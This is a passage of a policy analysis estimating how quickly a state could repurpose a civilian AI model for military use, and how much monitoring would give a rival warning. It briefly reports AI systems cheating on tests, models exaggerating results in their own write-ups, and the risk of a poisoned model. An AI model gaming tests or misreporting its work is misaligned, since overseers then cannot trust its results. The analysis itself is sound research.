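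Automated systems can do some of the building. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI that improves itself, describes a system called AIDE² that ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, which also did better on tasks the system had not seen. The designers hid some tests from it to discourage cheating, which reduced the cheating but did not stop it. Eight days is a better guide to the time needed for a tested improvement than the few hours an engineer might spend writing a first version.

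The first version may still be enough. A freight scaffold already has code for reading maps, timetables and stock records, and much of it would work for an army's depots. Engineers, or the model itself, could write the new connections within hours if they had the data in a usable form. Getting permission to use the army's databases counts as part of fielding time.

### When adaptation takes weeks

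#### Trial and error

Engineers rarely find good settings at the first attempt. Each run in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* took 2 to 6 hours, but the original set of experiments, including trials of different settings, used about 2,500 chip-hours on H100s. That would take 104 days on one chip, or about a day on 100 chips if the engineers knew in advance which settings they wanted to try.

They usually don't, because they learn from one round what to try in the next. A rough formula for repurposing latency is:

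repurposing latency = time to prepare data + number of rounds × (training time + testing time)

FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 full runs. Suppose each run took 6 hours to train and 2 to test. Forty runs would take 320 hours, or about 13 days, if done one after another, and 32 hours if done in four rounds of ten simultaneous runs. With more chips, the team would need fewer rounds, but each round would still take 8 hours, and a team that tried all 40 settings at once could not use early results to choose later settings.

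The findings were often hard to predict. Small batches of training examples disturbed the model's reasoning. Training it on examples of reasoning written by a larger model made the results worse, although this might have seemed an obvious way to improve them. Most runs passed through the data only once, to save computing power, even though five to ten passes worked best.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and the paper appeared in October. A company could therefore turn a new open model into a tested military one in less than three months, at least if it had begun collecting documents earlier. A team with an established method could presumably adapt the next model much faster.

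Testing can also take longer than training. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, which dealt with grading pupils' short answers, evaluating a model on 17,820 prompts took 40 to 50 hours on a university's older chips. A provider with better chips would need far less time. But extra chips do not help much if people have to judge the answers, as they would with military plans.

#### Missing data

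Data preparation is fast when a stronger model can already do the task. GPT-4o labelled the radiology reports used to train the smaller model. Both military projects used language models to turn documents into hundreds of thousands of questions and answers, so officers didn't have to write them. But FitzGerald and colleagues asked officers to check the tests, and a former army cyber expert wrote one set from scratch.

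This shortcut fails if no model can do the task yet, or if nobody has written down how to do it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources cover classified procedures less well. An army has access to its own classified procedures, but it may have few examples of what it wants the model to learn. Large troop movements under fire are rare, and the records seldom show what would have happened under a different plan. Exercises and simulations could produce more examples, but an exercise takes weeks to organise, and a simulation can mislead if its assumptions about the enemy are wrong.

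The military scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Both projects tested models mainly by asking questions whose answers were in documents, so an 86 per cent score on doctrine does not mean that a plan has an 86 per cent chance of working.

#### Can AI do the searching?

If models could run the trial and error themselves, the weeks might shrink to days. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to retrain a small general model for a particular test. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the untrained models and 51.1 per cent for human teams, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026). Its improvement was a little over a third of the human teams'. Newer models have appeared since March, so this is probably a low estimate of what agents can now do in ten hours.

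Inventing a new training method is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave recent models a problem that researchers had solved by having a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this solution and had to find one as good, running experiments that cost thousands of dollars in chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in this group, with 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method brought, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

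The test is relevant only to redirections that need a new training method. Neither military project needed one, and a state that wants its freight model to plan troop trains probably won't either. If the published methods failed, it would need a new one, and it could not rely on today's models to find it in a few days. The models' write-ups also exaggerated their results, and a government in a hurry might believe such a report and deploy an unfinished model.

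Published timings probably over-represent successes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, makes this complaint about reports of AI helping with AI research, and it likely applies to fine-tuning too. A team that spends a month failing to teach a model a specialist skill has less reason to write a paper. An analyst who treats these times as typical will therefore tend to underestimate repurposing latency for difficult tasks.

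### Moving computing power

A redirected model also needs chips to run on. A provider that serves the public already has many, and almost nothing about the chips limits them to civilian work.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains how a rack of chips serves a model to many users. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 GB. A rack of 72 linked chips keeps the weights in its memory. It processes a user's whole request at once, then writes the answer one token at a time, reading weights from memory again for each new token. Reading them for one user would waste most of the chips' capacity, so the rack handles hundreds of users together and shares each reading among them.

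A rack can process one user's request about troop trains in the same batch as another user's request about coal deliveries, with the same kind of arithmetic for both. To switch to a military task, the operator sends different requests if the task needs only a new prompt, or loads another file if it needs retrained weights. Loading a 500 GB file at 10 GB a second would take 50 seconds.

A government might have to deal with more than one company, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud providers. It might also have to look beyond the leading laboratories, because Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing is elsewhere.

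#### A tenth of a large provider's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A tenth of that is 174,300 H100-equivalents. How many agents this could run depends heavily on the type of chip. In Artificial Analysis benchmark results reported by NVIDIA, an H200 ran 1.4 agents at once and the newer GB300 ran 57.5, both at 30 tokens a second. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, while a GB300 has roughly 2.5 times as much.

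| Step | If all the chips are H200s | If all the chips are GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity moved, in H100-equivalents | 174,300 | 174,300 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 174,300 | 69,720 |
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| Agents running at once | About 244,000 | About 4 million |

OpenAI has a mixture of chips, so its figure would be somewhere between the two. Electricity use gives a rough check. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a tenth of which is 190 megawatts. If half of that 190 megawatts reached the chips, the benchmark's figures per megawatt would give about 247,000 agents on H200s or 5.8 million on GB300s.

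These estimates are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, and OpenAI's models may need more or less computing power. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system for the benchmark, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, so the gap between the chips may be smaller than it looks. The totals are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, with much of the growth coming from newer chips.

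An agent can do more or less work in a day than a person. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day on software tasks. An agent running around the clock at 30 tokens a second produces 2.6 million tokens a day, which is between a third of a person's daily work and a little over three times that work. On that basis, 244,000 agents would equal between 79,000 and 790,000 people, but only on tasks that the model can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organisation gave six leading models some of its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

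Most military tasks would need far less than a tenth of a provider's chips. A planning staff that wanted 1,000 agents could run them on 18 GB300s, a quarter of one rack, or on about 714 H200s. Computing power is a real limit only for uses that improve with scale, such as attacking thousands of networks at once.

An operator could divert even a tenth of its computing power without taking any from paying customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it could have freed a tenth of the total by giving up a fifth of what it used for research. Taking that tenth from customers would be more disruptive. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold, which leaves few chips idle. The operator could still reassign chips within hours, but users would get slower service or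 higher prices.

#### Training a new frontier model

If prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding all fail, a state may need a better model, which takes much longer. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, the same tenth of OpenAI's capacity would need 83 days to repeat Grok 4's training run. On Epoch AI's trend, a frontier model from a year later would need five times as much computing, or 415 days. OpenAI's whole 2025 fleet could train that later model in about 41 days if the company stopped all research and stopped serving customers, and if the chips worked together as well as they do in smaller groups.

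Scattered data centres that can run AI agents probably wouldn't work as well for training. Agents can work independently, but training changes one set of weights repeatedly, and each change depends on the last. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast links, and after a certain point adding more chips saves little time.

The final training run is also a small part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developers use those experiments to choose the data, design and settings before they commit months of computing to them. After the final run, they still have to teach the model to follow instructions and test it. A state that needed a new frontier model would therefore have to allow months, even if it already owned all the chips. Matching an older model is much easier. Epoch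 AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

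## Timing the organisational steps: what armed forces needed to put commercial models to work

Once engineers have a working troop-planning model, the army still has to get it to the officers who will use it. The railway example allowed 40 days for this, a number chosen only for illustration. Real fielding times are easiest to find for the United States, whose armed forces began adopting commercial language models in 2024 and in 2026 had to replace the one they relied on most.

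Putting a commercial model into service usually takes six or seven steps. The ministry or one of its contractors signs a contract with the provider. Security officials approve the system for information up to a given level of secrecy, an approval Americans call an authorization to operate. Engineers install the model on a network cut off from the public internet and link it to the army's data. Testers check its work, and staff learn to use it. If the model will steer or fire a weapon, engineers must also link it to the weapon.

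These steps can overlap or happen in a different order. Anthropic's model Claude was on a classified network by November 2024, but the company announced its $200 million defence contract only in July 2025, according to Air Force Times. An analyst who timed each step separately and added the times would therefore overestimate the total.

### GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud

In 2022 Microsoft started work on a language model that American intelligence agencies could use without an internet connection. Manson (2024) reports in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the project took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The team wasn't sure at first how to do it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 went live on the isolated system on 2 May 2024, and about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

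When Microsoft deployed GPT-4 for the Pentagon in 2024, the department could not yet use it for top-secret work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that the government first had to accredit the system, and that Microsoft's William Chappell declined to predict a date because officials controlled that process. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced the authorization on 16 January 2025, about eight and a half months after the model went live.

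Installation and approval together took a little over two years, but Microsoft began before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Counted from that release, the agencies were 22 months behind the public.

The authorised service also offered GPT-4o, a newer model that OpenAI released less than two weeks after the isolated system went live. Microsoft evidently added it while officials were still reviewing the system, without repeating the 18 months of construction. Most of that time had gone into building somewhere to run a model, and the next model could run there too.

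Each classification level needed its own approval. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) reports that the service was approved for sensitive unclassified work in September 2024, top-secret work in January 2025, and the Defense Department's secret work in early February. Top-secret approval came before secret approval because the two followed separate procedures, one under the intelligence agencies' rules and the other run by the Defense Department's own information systems agency.

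### Claude's shorter route

Anthropic reached classified networks through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Palantir already had an environment, hosted by Amazon's cloud business, that the Defense Department had accredited for secret information. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude had become available in that environment earlier that month.

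| Model | Public release | On a classified network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Authorised January 2025, top secret | 22 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Authorised January 2025, top secret | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5, first version | June 2024 | Available November 2024, secret | Under 5 months |

The comparison slightly favours Palantir, because secret networks have looser requirements than top-secret ones and Anthropic did not say when the work on Claude began. Still, the accredited environment probably explains much of the difference, because the time spent on it came before anyone knew that Claude would use it.

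An approved model may also go largely unused. By February 2025 officials had authorised Microsoft's OpenAI service at every classification level, yet a year later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had been the department's one primary provider. The approval date is therefore a poor guide to when an army starts to depend on a model.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shorten all these gaps. In a memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Future purchases were to depend heavily on whether a supplier could meet that deadline.

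Most of the memo's methods remove obstacles. Hegseth listed security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate. A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Offices would accept each other's security approvals instead of repeating the reviews, and anyone who refused the AI office's request for data would have to justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what their users intend.

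The memo is evidence of what the department wanted, but the department's performance since then has been mixed. Its main AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said then that other models would follow soon. DefenseScoop reported in early February that ChatGPT was on its way. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, nearly nine months after the portal opened. When they arrived, they were approved only for sensitive unclassified information.

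The 30-day rule is about getting new versions quickly once a supplier is in place, so this isn't a fair test of it. A supplier's first model requires a contract and a security review that later versions can partly skip. But a rival worried about a civilian model would also want to know how long first models take to arrive, and these still took months.

People in the industry said in May 2026 that approvals for classified networks, which used to take 18 months or more, were now taking less than three months, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters.

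### Replacing Claude

By early 2026 the US armed forces were using Claude to analyse intelligence, help plan operations and find targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that it allow all lawful uses. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its work to another provider.

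| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to drop Anthropic, and OpenAI announces a deal within hours | 0 |
| 17 March | A senior official says the move away from Claude in operations against Iran is more than a month from starting | 18 |
| 1 May | Eight companies have agreements for classified networks | 63 |
| 27 August | Six months are up | 181 |
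| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok open on GenAI.mil | 185 |
| 10 September | Michael estimates that about 90 per cent of the classified work has moved | 195 |

OpenAI reached its deal quickly partly because the two sides had already been talking. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael had approached OpenAI during the dispute, looking for alternatives. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the company's own limits, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. A government that needs a model urgently may still have to bargain over such terms, although in this case the bargaining took very little time.

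The agreements of 1 May gave the Pentagon more suppliers to choose from. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon named seven companies in the morning and added an eighth, Oracle, within hours. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists all eight, among them Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Not all of them offered a replacement for Claude, because NVIDIA mainly makes chips and Amazon mainly rents out computing power.

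#### Swapping the model and moving the work

Changing the model was the easy part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that removing and installing models was simple.

Moving the work took far longer. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained many prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere, staff stood to lose agents they had made to search large collections of data. Some went back to searching by hand in Microsoft Excel.

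Staff also had to relearn which answers to check, because each model makes characteristic mistakes that daily users learn to look for. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried in Scientific American that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most around Claude.

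Officials disagreed in public about how hard it would be to replace Anthropic's models. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, Michael said in March that the department had already deployed OpenAI's model "in the last few weeks", that the work was very similar from one model to another and that disruption would be minimal. That same month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start the move from the Anthropic products in use against Iran. Both may have been right, because engineers can have a new model running before anyone has moved any tasks to it.

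The most pessimistic forecast, from Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, proved too long. He told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September Michael was saying that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago". He hoped to finish by the end of the month. The six-month deadline had passed by then, whether counted from Trump's order or from the formal notice to Anthropic in early March.

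Michael has an interest in describing the move as a success, and did not explain what the 90 per cent measured. If it counted systems, the remaining tenth might have included those hardest to move. Even so, the estimate gives a rough range for replacing a model that an army uses widely, from minutes to install the new one to more than six months to move everything people had built on the old one.

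#### What the six months measure

Some of the delay came from reluctance to switch models. Many users preferred Claude, and Air Force Times found that staff were stalling because they expected the dispute to end. One agency's chief information officer was openly counting on a settlement before the deadline. That expectation had some basis, since a federal judge ruled the action against Anthropic unlawful in late August, although a second case was still open. An army that wanted its new model would presumably have moved faster.

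These were not purely peacetime delays, however. The United States was at war with Iran for part of this period, and Fortune reports that the armed forces kept using Claude to help identify targets after the order to drop it. War gives an army a reason to hurry, but also a reason to keep a tool that works rather than switch to an untried one during operations. A state redirecting a civilian model would have less reason to delay if it had no earlier tool to give up.

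Replacing Claude also differs from a first conversion in ways that could make the estimate too low or too high. The secure networks, data links and trained users already existed, which saved time. But engineers also had to take apart old work, which a force converting a freight model to its first military job would not have to do.

### Getting access and getting work done

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million of the roughly 3 million Defense Department personnel GenAI.mil was meant to serve had used it within five months of its launch. A chat window requires little training, and other software doesn't have to be rebuilt around it, so an army can provide access almost as fast as it can create accounts.

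Even with access, they could not do everything that the same kind of model allowed elsewhere. In September one official told Vincent that a 20-minute task at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox. This is one person's impression, and the task force behind the portal had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents since at least July. But it suggests that an analyst should check what users can do with a model before counting it as fielded. A million chat accounts may not be enough if the threshold is a headquarters that fights with AI-made plans.

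### How quickly Chinese military bodies took up DeepSeek

The Pentagon had to negotiate with companies that could refuse. Chinese military buyers could skip that step from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, for anyone to download. A military laboratory could install R1 on its own computers without signing a contract.

The first public signs of military interest came within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January. In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. In March the South China Morning Post reported that military hospitals had begun using the company's models to support doctors. In May researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken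 human planners 48 hours.

Reuters later reviewed Chinese patents, research papers and procurement notices, and reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek. A tender is a request for something the buyer does not yet have. An arms maker may also add a fashionable name to a vehicle it had been developing for years, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products existed. The Xi'an result measures how fast the software ran, not how good its answers were or whether any headquarters used them.

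The Chinese evidence supports an estimate that military experiments with an open model start within weeks. It is much weaker on fielding, because outsiders cannot see when a Chinese unit came to rely on a model. The hospitals are probably the firmest case of real use but also the least alarming, since a hospital can test a model on medical questions without connecting it to war plans.

### Removable and physical delays

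Some delays are removable because a rule causes them, and a government can shorten or cancel them by changing the rule. Other delays are physical, in a loose sense that includes the time people need to learn. However urgent the matter is, somebody still has to build a computer, connect a database or learn a new tool.

| Step | Evidence from the United States | What a government could remove | What would remain |
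|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | OpenAI announced a deal within hours | Tendering rules and most paperwork | Getting a provider to agree |
| Security approval | About 8.5 months for GPT-4, and reportedly under 3 months by May 2026 | Nearly all of it | A greater risk of leaks and sabotage |
| Installation | 18 months for the first top-secret system, and minutes to swap a model later | Little | Building secure hardware, if none exists |
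| Data links | Months to rebuild the work around Claude | Refusals to share data | Connecting and cleaning the data |
| Testing | Part of the accreditation of GPT-4 | Most formal tests | Finding the mistakes in use |
| Staff training | 1.3 million chat users in 5 months, but slower for heavy users | Very little | Learning what the model gets wrong |
| Link to weapons | None for Claude as of March 2026 | Policy limits | Engineering and trials |

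If approval times really fell from 18 months to three, the government could remove at least five-sixths of the wait by changing its own procedures, even without a national emergency. The figure comes second-hand from people in an industry that wants to sell to the Pentagon, and the newer approvals may have been for simpler systems or for networks that were already in good order. But a fall in approval times is consistent with the memo, and a government that expected war could shorten them further.

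When an army waives a check, the danger that the check was meant to prevent remains. Manson explains that the GPT-4 on the isolated cloud could read files but not learn from them, to keep secrets out of the model. According to Fortune, Michael feared that someone at a supplier might "poison the model", for example by training it to invent things on purpose. An army that skipped its reviews would accept such risks just when a wrong answer could do most harm, and some governments would hesitate to do that.

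A rival cannot know in advance which kind it faces. If it counts every peacetime delay, it will expect more warning than it may get in a crisis. When planning for the worst case, it would be safer for the rival to count only the physical delays and treat those the other state can remove as extra time it may not get.

### Preparation in the open

Even physical delays can be over before a breakout starts, as they were for the models installed on Microsoft's isolated cloud after GPT-4. A state that has built secure data centres, connected its army's databases and trained its officers to use one model has already done most of the slow work needed to adopt the next.

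A state can make all these preparations without contradicting a declaration of civilian use. Suppose the state that truthfully declared its model was for planning freight also openly runs an older, weaker model at army headquarters. If it then decides to use the freight model for troop movements, engineers can load it onto the army's network in place of the old one, where the data links and trained users are already in place. A lawful stockpile of low-enriched uranium gives a state a similar head start towards a nuclear weapon.

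In the January memo, Hegseth asked for this kind of readiness. Programme managers have to buy systems in which outsiders can replace one component without the main contractor's help. The stated reason is to keep up with commercial progress. After the dispute with Anthropic, officials added that they didn't want to depend on one supplier. Both aims are sensible, and with such systems an army could also take a model out of civilian service and use it with less delay.

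The replacement of Claude suggests a limit to this. Some prompts and habits that suited one model did not suit another, and moving the work still took months. Michael expects future changes to be easier because the leading models will become more alike as they learn from similar uses, but he wanted to show that the change was painless. A headquarters could also get some benefit from a new model long before it had moved everything, so the six months are a better guide to the time needed for a complete replacement than for a first useful plan.

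The 40 days in the railway example would therefore be very fast for an army building its first secure system, but rather slow for a headquarters that only needed to load a new model into software it already used. A rival estimating fielding time would learn more from finding out whether the army already has any model connected to its operational data than from examining the freight model.

### Uses that need little fielding

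Of the four military uses considered earlier, offensive cyber operations need the least from the rest of the armed forces. A small unit can run the model on ordinary rented servers, without waiting for an army to clean up its supply records or train thousands of officers. The unit still needs permission to attack and knowledge of the target, but it may already have both. In Martin's account of the May agreements, Michael said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk but called its Mythos model "a separate national security moment", a small sign that officials saw cyber capabilities as a distinct case.

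A few scientists with access to a model and the published literature can work on a weapon design without a military network, at least until they need classified test results.

Whether intelligence analysis and planning need military fielding depends on the information they use. An analyst who works from newspapers and commercial satellite pictures needs only an account with a commercial model, and the official who worked faster at home had gained most of the benefit without the military fielding anything. Work that depends on secret reports or the positions of real units needs an approved network and links to the data, and the American cases suggest that a force with neither would need months to put them in place.

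Giving models control of weapons probably takes longest, but there is little evidence for estimating how long. In March 2026, when Claude had been on classified networks for about 16 months, Kahn said it had no connection to anything that could fire. Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on autonomous weapons help explain why general-purpose models did not control weapons, so those 16 months are weak evidence of how fast engineers could have made the connection if the companies and the Pentagon had both wanted it.

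## Working out the warning that is left

The remaining warning is the breakout time minus the detection delay and the response delay. Nobody has published a measurement of either delay for a change in how a state uses an AI model, so an analyst has to estimate them from what such a change would look like from outside.

### When the evidence comes too late

A rival can detect a change of use only if the change leaves some trace. Somebody then has to collect the trace, and analysts have to connect it to the declared model. The rival's government also has to believe the analysts. Many governments did not believe American officials when they warned that Russia would invade Ukraine.

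*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. A run of that size needs many chips, a lot of power and much coordination, so monitors could find evidence of it before the model is complete. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning", since the rival can no longer stop the other state from having the model.

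Daley's point about training runs applies even more strongly to a change of use, because a data centre draws about the same power whether its chips are used to plan coal deliveries or troop trains. The remaining traces are mostly human or administrative, such as an informer, a procurement notice or a new link between a civilian data centre and an army network. Reuters' review of how Chinese military buyers took up DeepSeek's R1 drew on public documents, yet it appeared nine months after the model's release, and a state breaking a promise would be more careful about what it made public.

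Response delay depends on the answer the rival chooses. A government can shorten the delay by preparing the answer in advance, or by letting commanders act before anyone has confirmed the evidence. The second method is dangerous. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). If a country's missiles cannot survive an attack but can launch within fifteen minutes of an alarm, its leaders must choose between risking a war by mistake and risking the loss of the missiles.

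Forces that can survive an attack give leaders time to check whether a warning is real. Schelling therefore treated warning time and survivability as partial substitutes that compete for the same money. A government worried about cyberattacks can similarly spend on watching the other state's models or on networks that could withstand a surprise attack.

### How much monitoring deters a cheat

Warning also affects whether a state breaks its commitment at all, since a state that expects its rival to find out in time has less to gain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring this takes for an agreement to pause the development of more capable AI. In the main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader can restart too, but it keeps its lead only if:

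detection delay + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up

The follower needs 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes.

The response window, *w*, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. It is the longest that detection can take and still be useful. If catching up takes twelve months and restarting takes two, the leader has to discover the cheating within ten.

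Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month while the cheating lasts. The chance of at least one finding within the window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). More monitoring raises *m*, so evidence tends to arrive sooner.

Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on what each country gains and loses. Gan gives a country 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not answer in time, and 1 if both race. These totals combine the value of surviving, the value of strategic control, the cost of development and the risk of a catastrophe, which is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. A country that cheats can expect:

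(chance of escaping detection × 3.2) + (chance of detection in time × 1)

This comes to 2.5, the same as for honest behaviour, when the chance of escaping is 68 per cent. Any better chance of escaping makes cheating worthwhile, so monitoring must give at least a 32 per cent chance of detection in time. The rate this requires is:

m = ξ / w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) = 0.383

The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the temptation to cheat. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ 12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate monitors would wait 31 months on average for evidence. Even this rate deters cheating, because a country gains only 0.7 points if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the other country finds out in time.

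Each country will also accept only a limited rate of monitoring. Each loses 27 points to monitoring for every finding per month and gains 1.5 points more from cooperation than from a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the shortest window that monitoring can protect is 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

A government might reasonably want better odds than 32 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of detection within 12 months, it would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the ceiling. Daley uses the talks on banning nuclear tests to show that how much doubt to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither side based its number on seismic evidence.

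The ceiling may also be too high, because Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. Daley expects the risk to secrets to grow as monitoring improves, because better analysis can extract more from the same records.

#### A window that shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's example. Their models stay as they were, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up sooner. It needs 12 months if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of cooperation.

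These dates assume that the leader can restart at once. If it needs two months to restart, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.9, eight months earlier.

Detection also deters the follower only if the leader would restart in response. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1 point to the leader and waiting while the follower advances is worth 0.6. When Gan assumes a much higher risk of catastrophe in a race, about 80 per cent, the leader prefers to wait. No amount of monitoring then deters the follower until safety research has made a race less dangerous, which takes about six months.

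Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and the dates depend heavily on them. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain worthwhile until at least month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. The relation between the window and the monitoring it requires is more useful than any of the dates.

### A window of one day

Gan models secret gains in capability, but does not apply the model to a state that puts an existing AI system to a new use. The calculation below extends it to that case. It keeps Gan's values for temptation and monitoring cost, for lack of better figures, and defines the window as breakout time minus response delay. A month counts as 30 days.

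| Response window | Findings needed a month | Compared with the ceiling | Average wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.6 times | 31 months |
| 6.9 months | 0.056 | Equal | 18 months |
| 30 days | 0.38 | 7 times | 78 days |
| 7 days | 1.6 | 30 times | 18 days |
| 1 day | 11.5 | About 200 times | 2.6 days |

If a state needed three days to redirect a model and its rival needed two to respond, the rival would have one day to find out. Deterring the state would take about 11.5 findings a month, roughly 200 times what Gan's countries would pay for. With the most monitoring those countries would pay for, the rival would have roughly one chance in 540 of finding out in time.

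The result hardly depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Monitoring at the ceiling would deter a breach with a one-day window only if successful cheating gained less than 0.003 points instead of 0.7. A declaration about freight planning probably matters less to both states than a pause in all AI development, but lower stakes would also make them willing to spend less on monitoring.

Cheaper monitoring could make more difference. Software that reported every hour might cost far less than teams of inspectors, perhaps even 200 times less. But the software would still have to reveal what each request was for, and a state might refuse to reveal that at any price.

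Gan's model also leaves out false alarms, because it assumes that every finding is true. A rival with a 12-month window can spend weeks checking a suspicious report. With a one-day window, it would have to act on the report almost at once, which is the choice Schelling feared for leaders with vulnerable missiles. If the response takes longer than the breakout, the window is zero and even instant detection comes too late.

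### Estimates for the four redirections

The next table gives low and high estimates, in days, for each step of the four redirections, using the thresholds suggested earlier. M marks a figure measured from the dates of a real case, C a figure calculated partly from measurements and partly from assumptions, and A an assumption.

| Redirection | Repurposing latency | Fielding time | Detection delay | Response delay |
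|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | 0 (A) to 13 (C) | 0 (A) to 7 (A) | 2 (A) to 90 (A) | 7 (A) to 60 (A) |
| Intelligence analysis and planning support | 1 (A) to 90 (M) | 7 (A) to 195 (M) | 7 (A) to 90 (A) | 10 (A) to 60 (A) |
| Weapons research | 13 (C) to 415 (C) | 0 (A) to 14 (A) | 14 (A) to 180 (A) | 30 (A) to 180 (A) |
| Control of weapons in the field | 30 (A) to 365 (A) | 90 (A) to 730 (A) | 14 (A) to 180 (A) | 30 (A) to 180 (A) |

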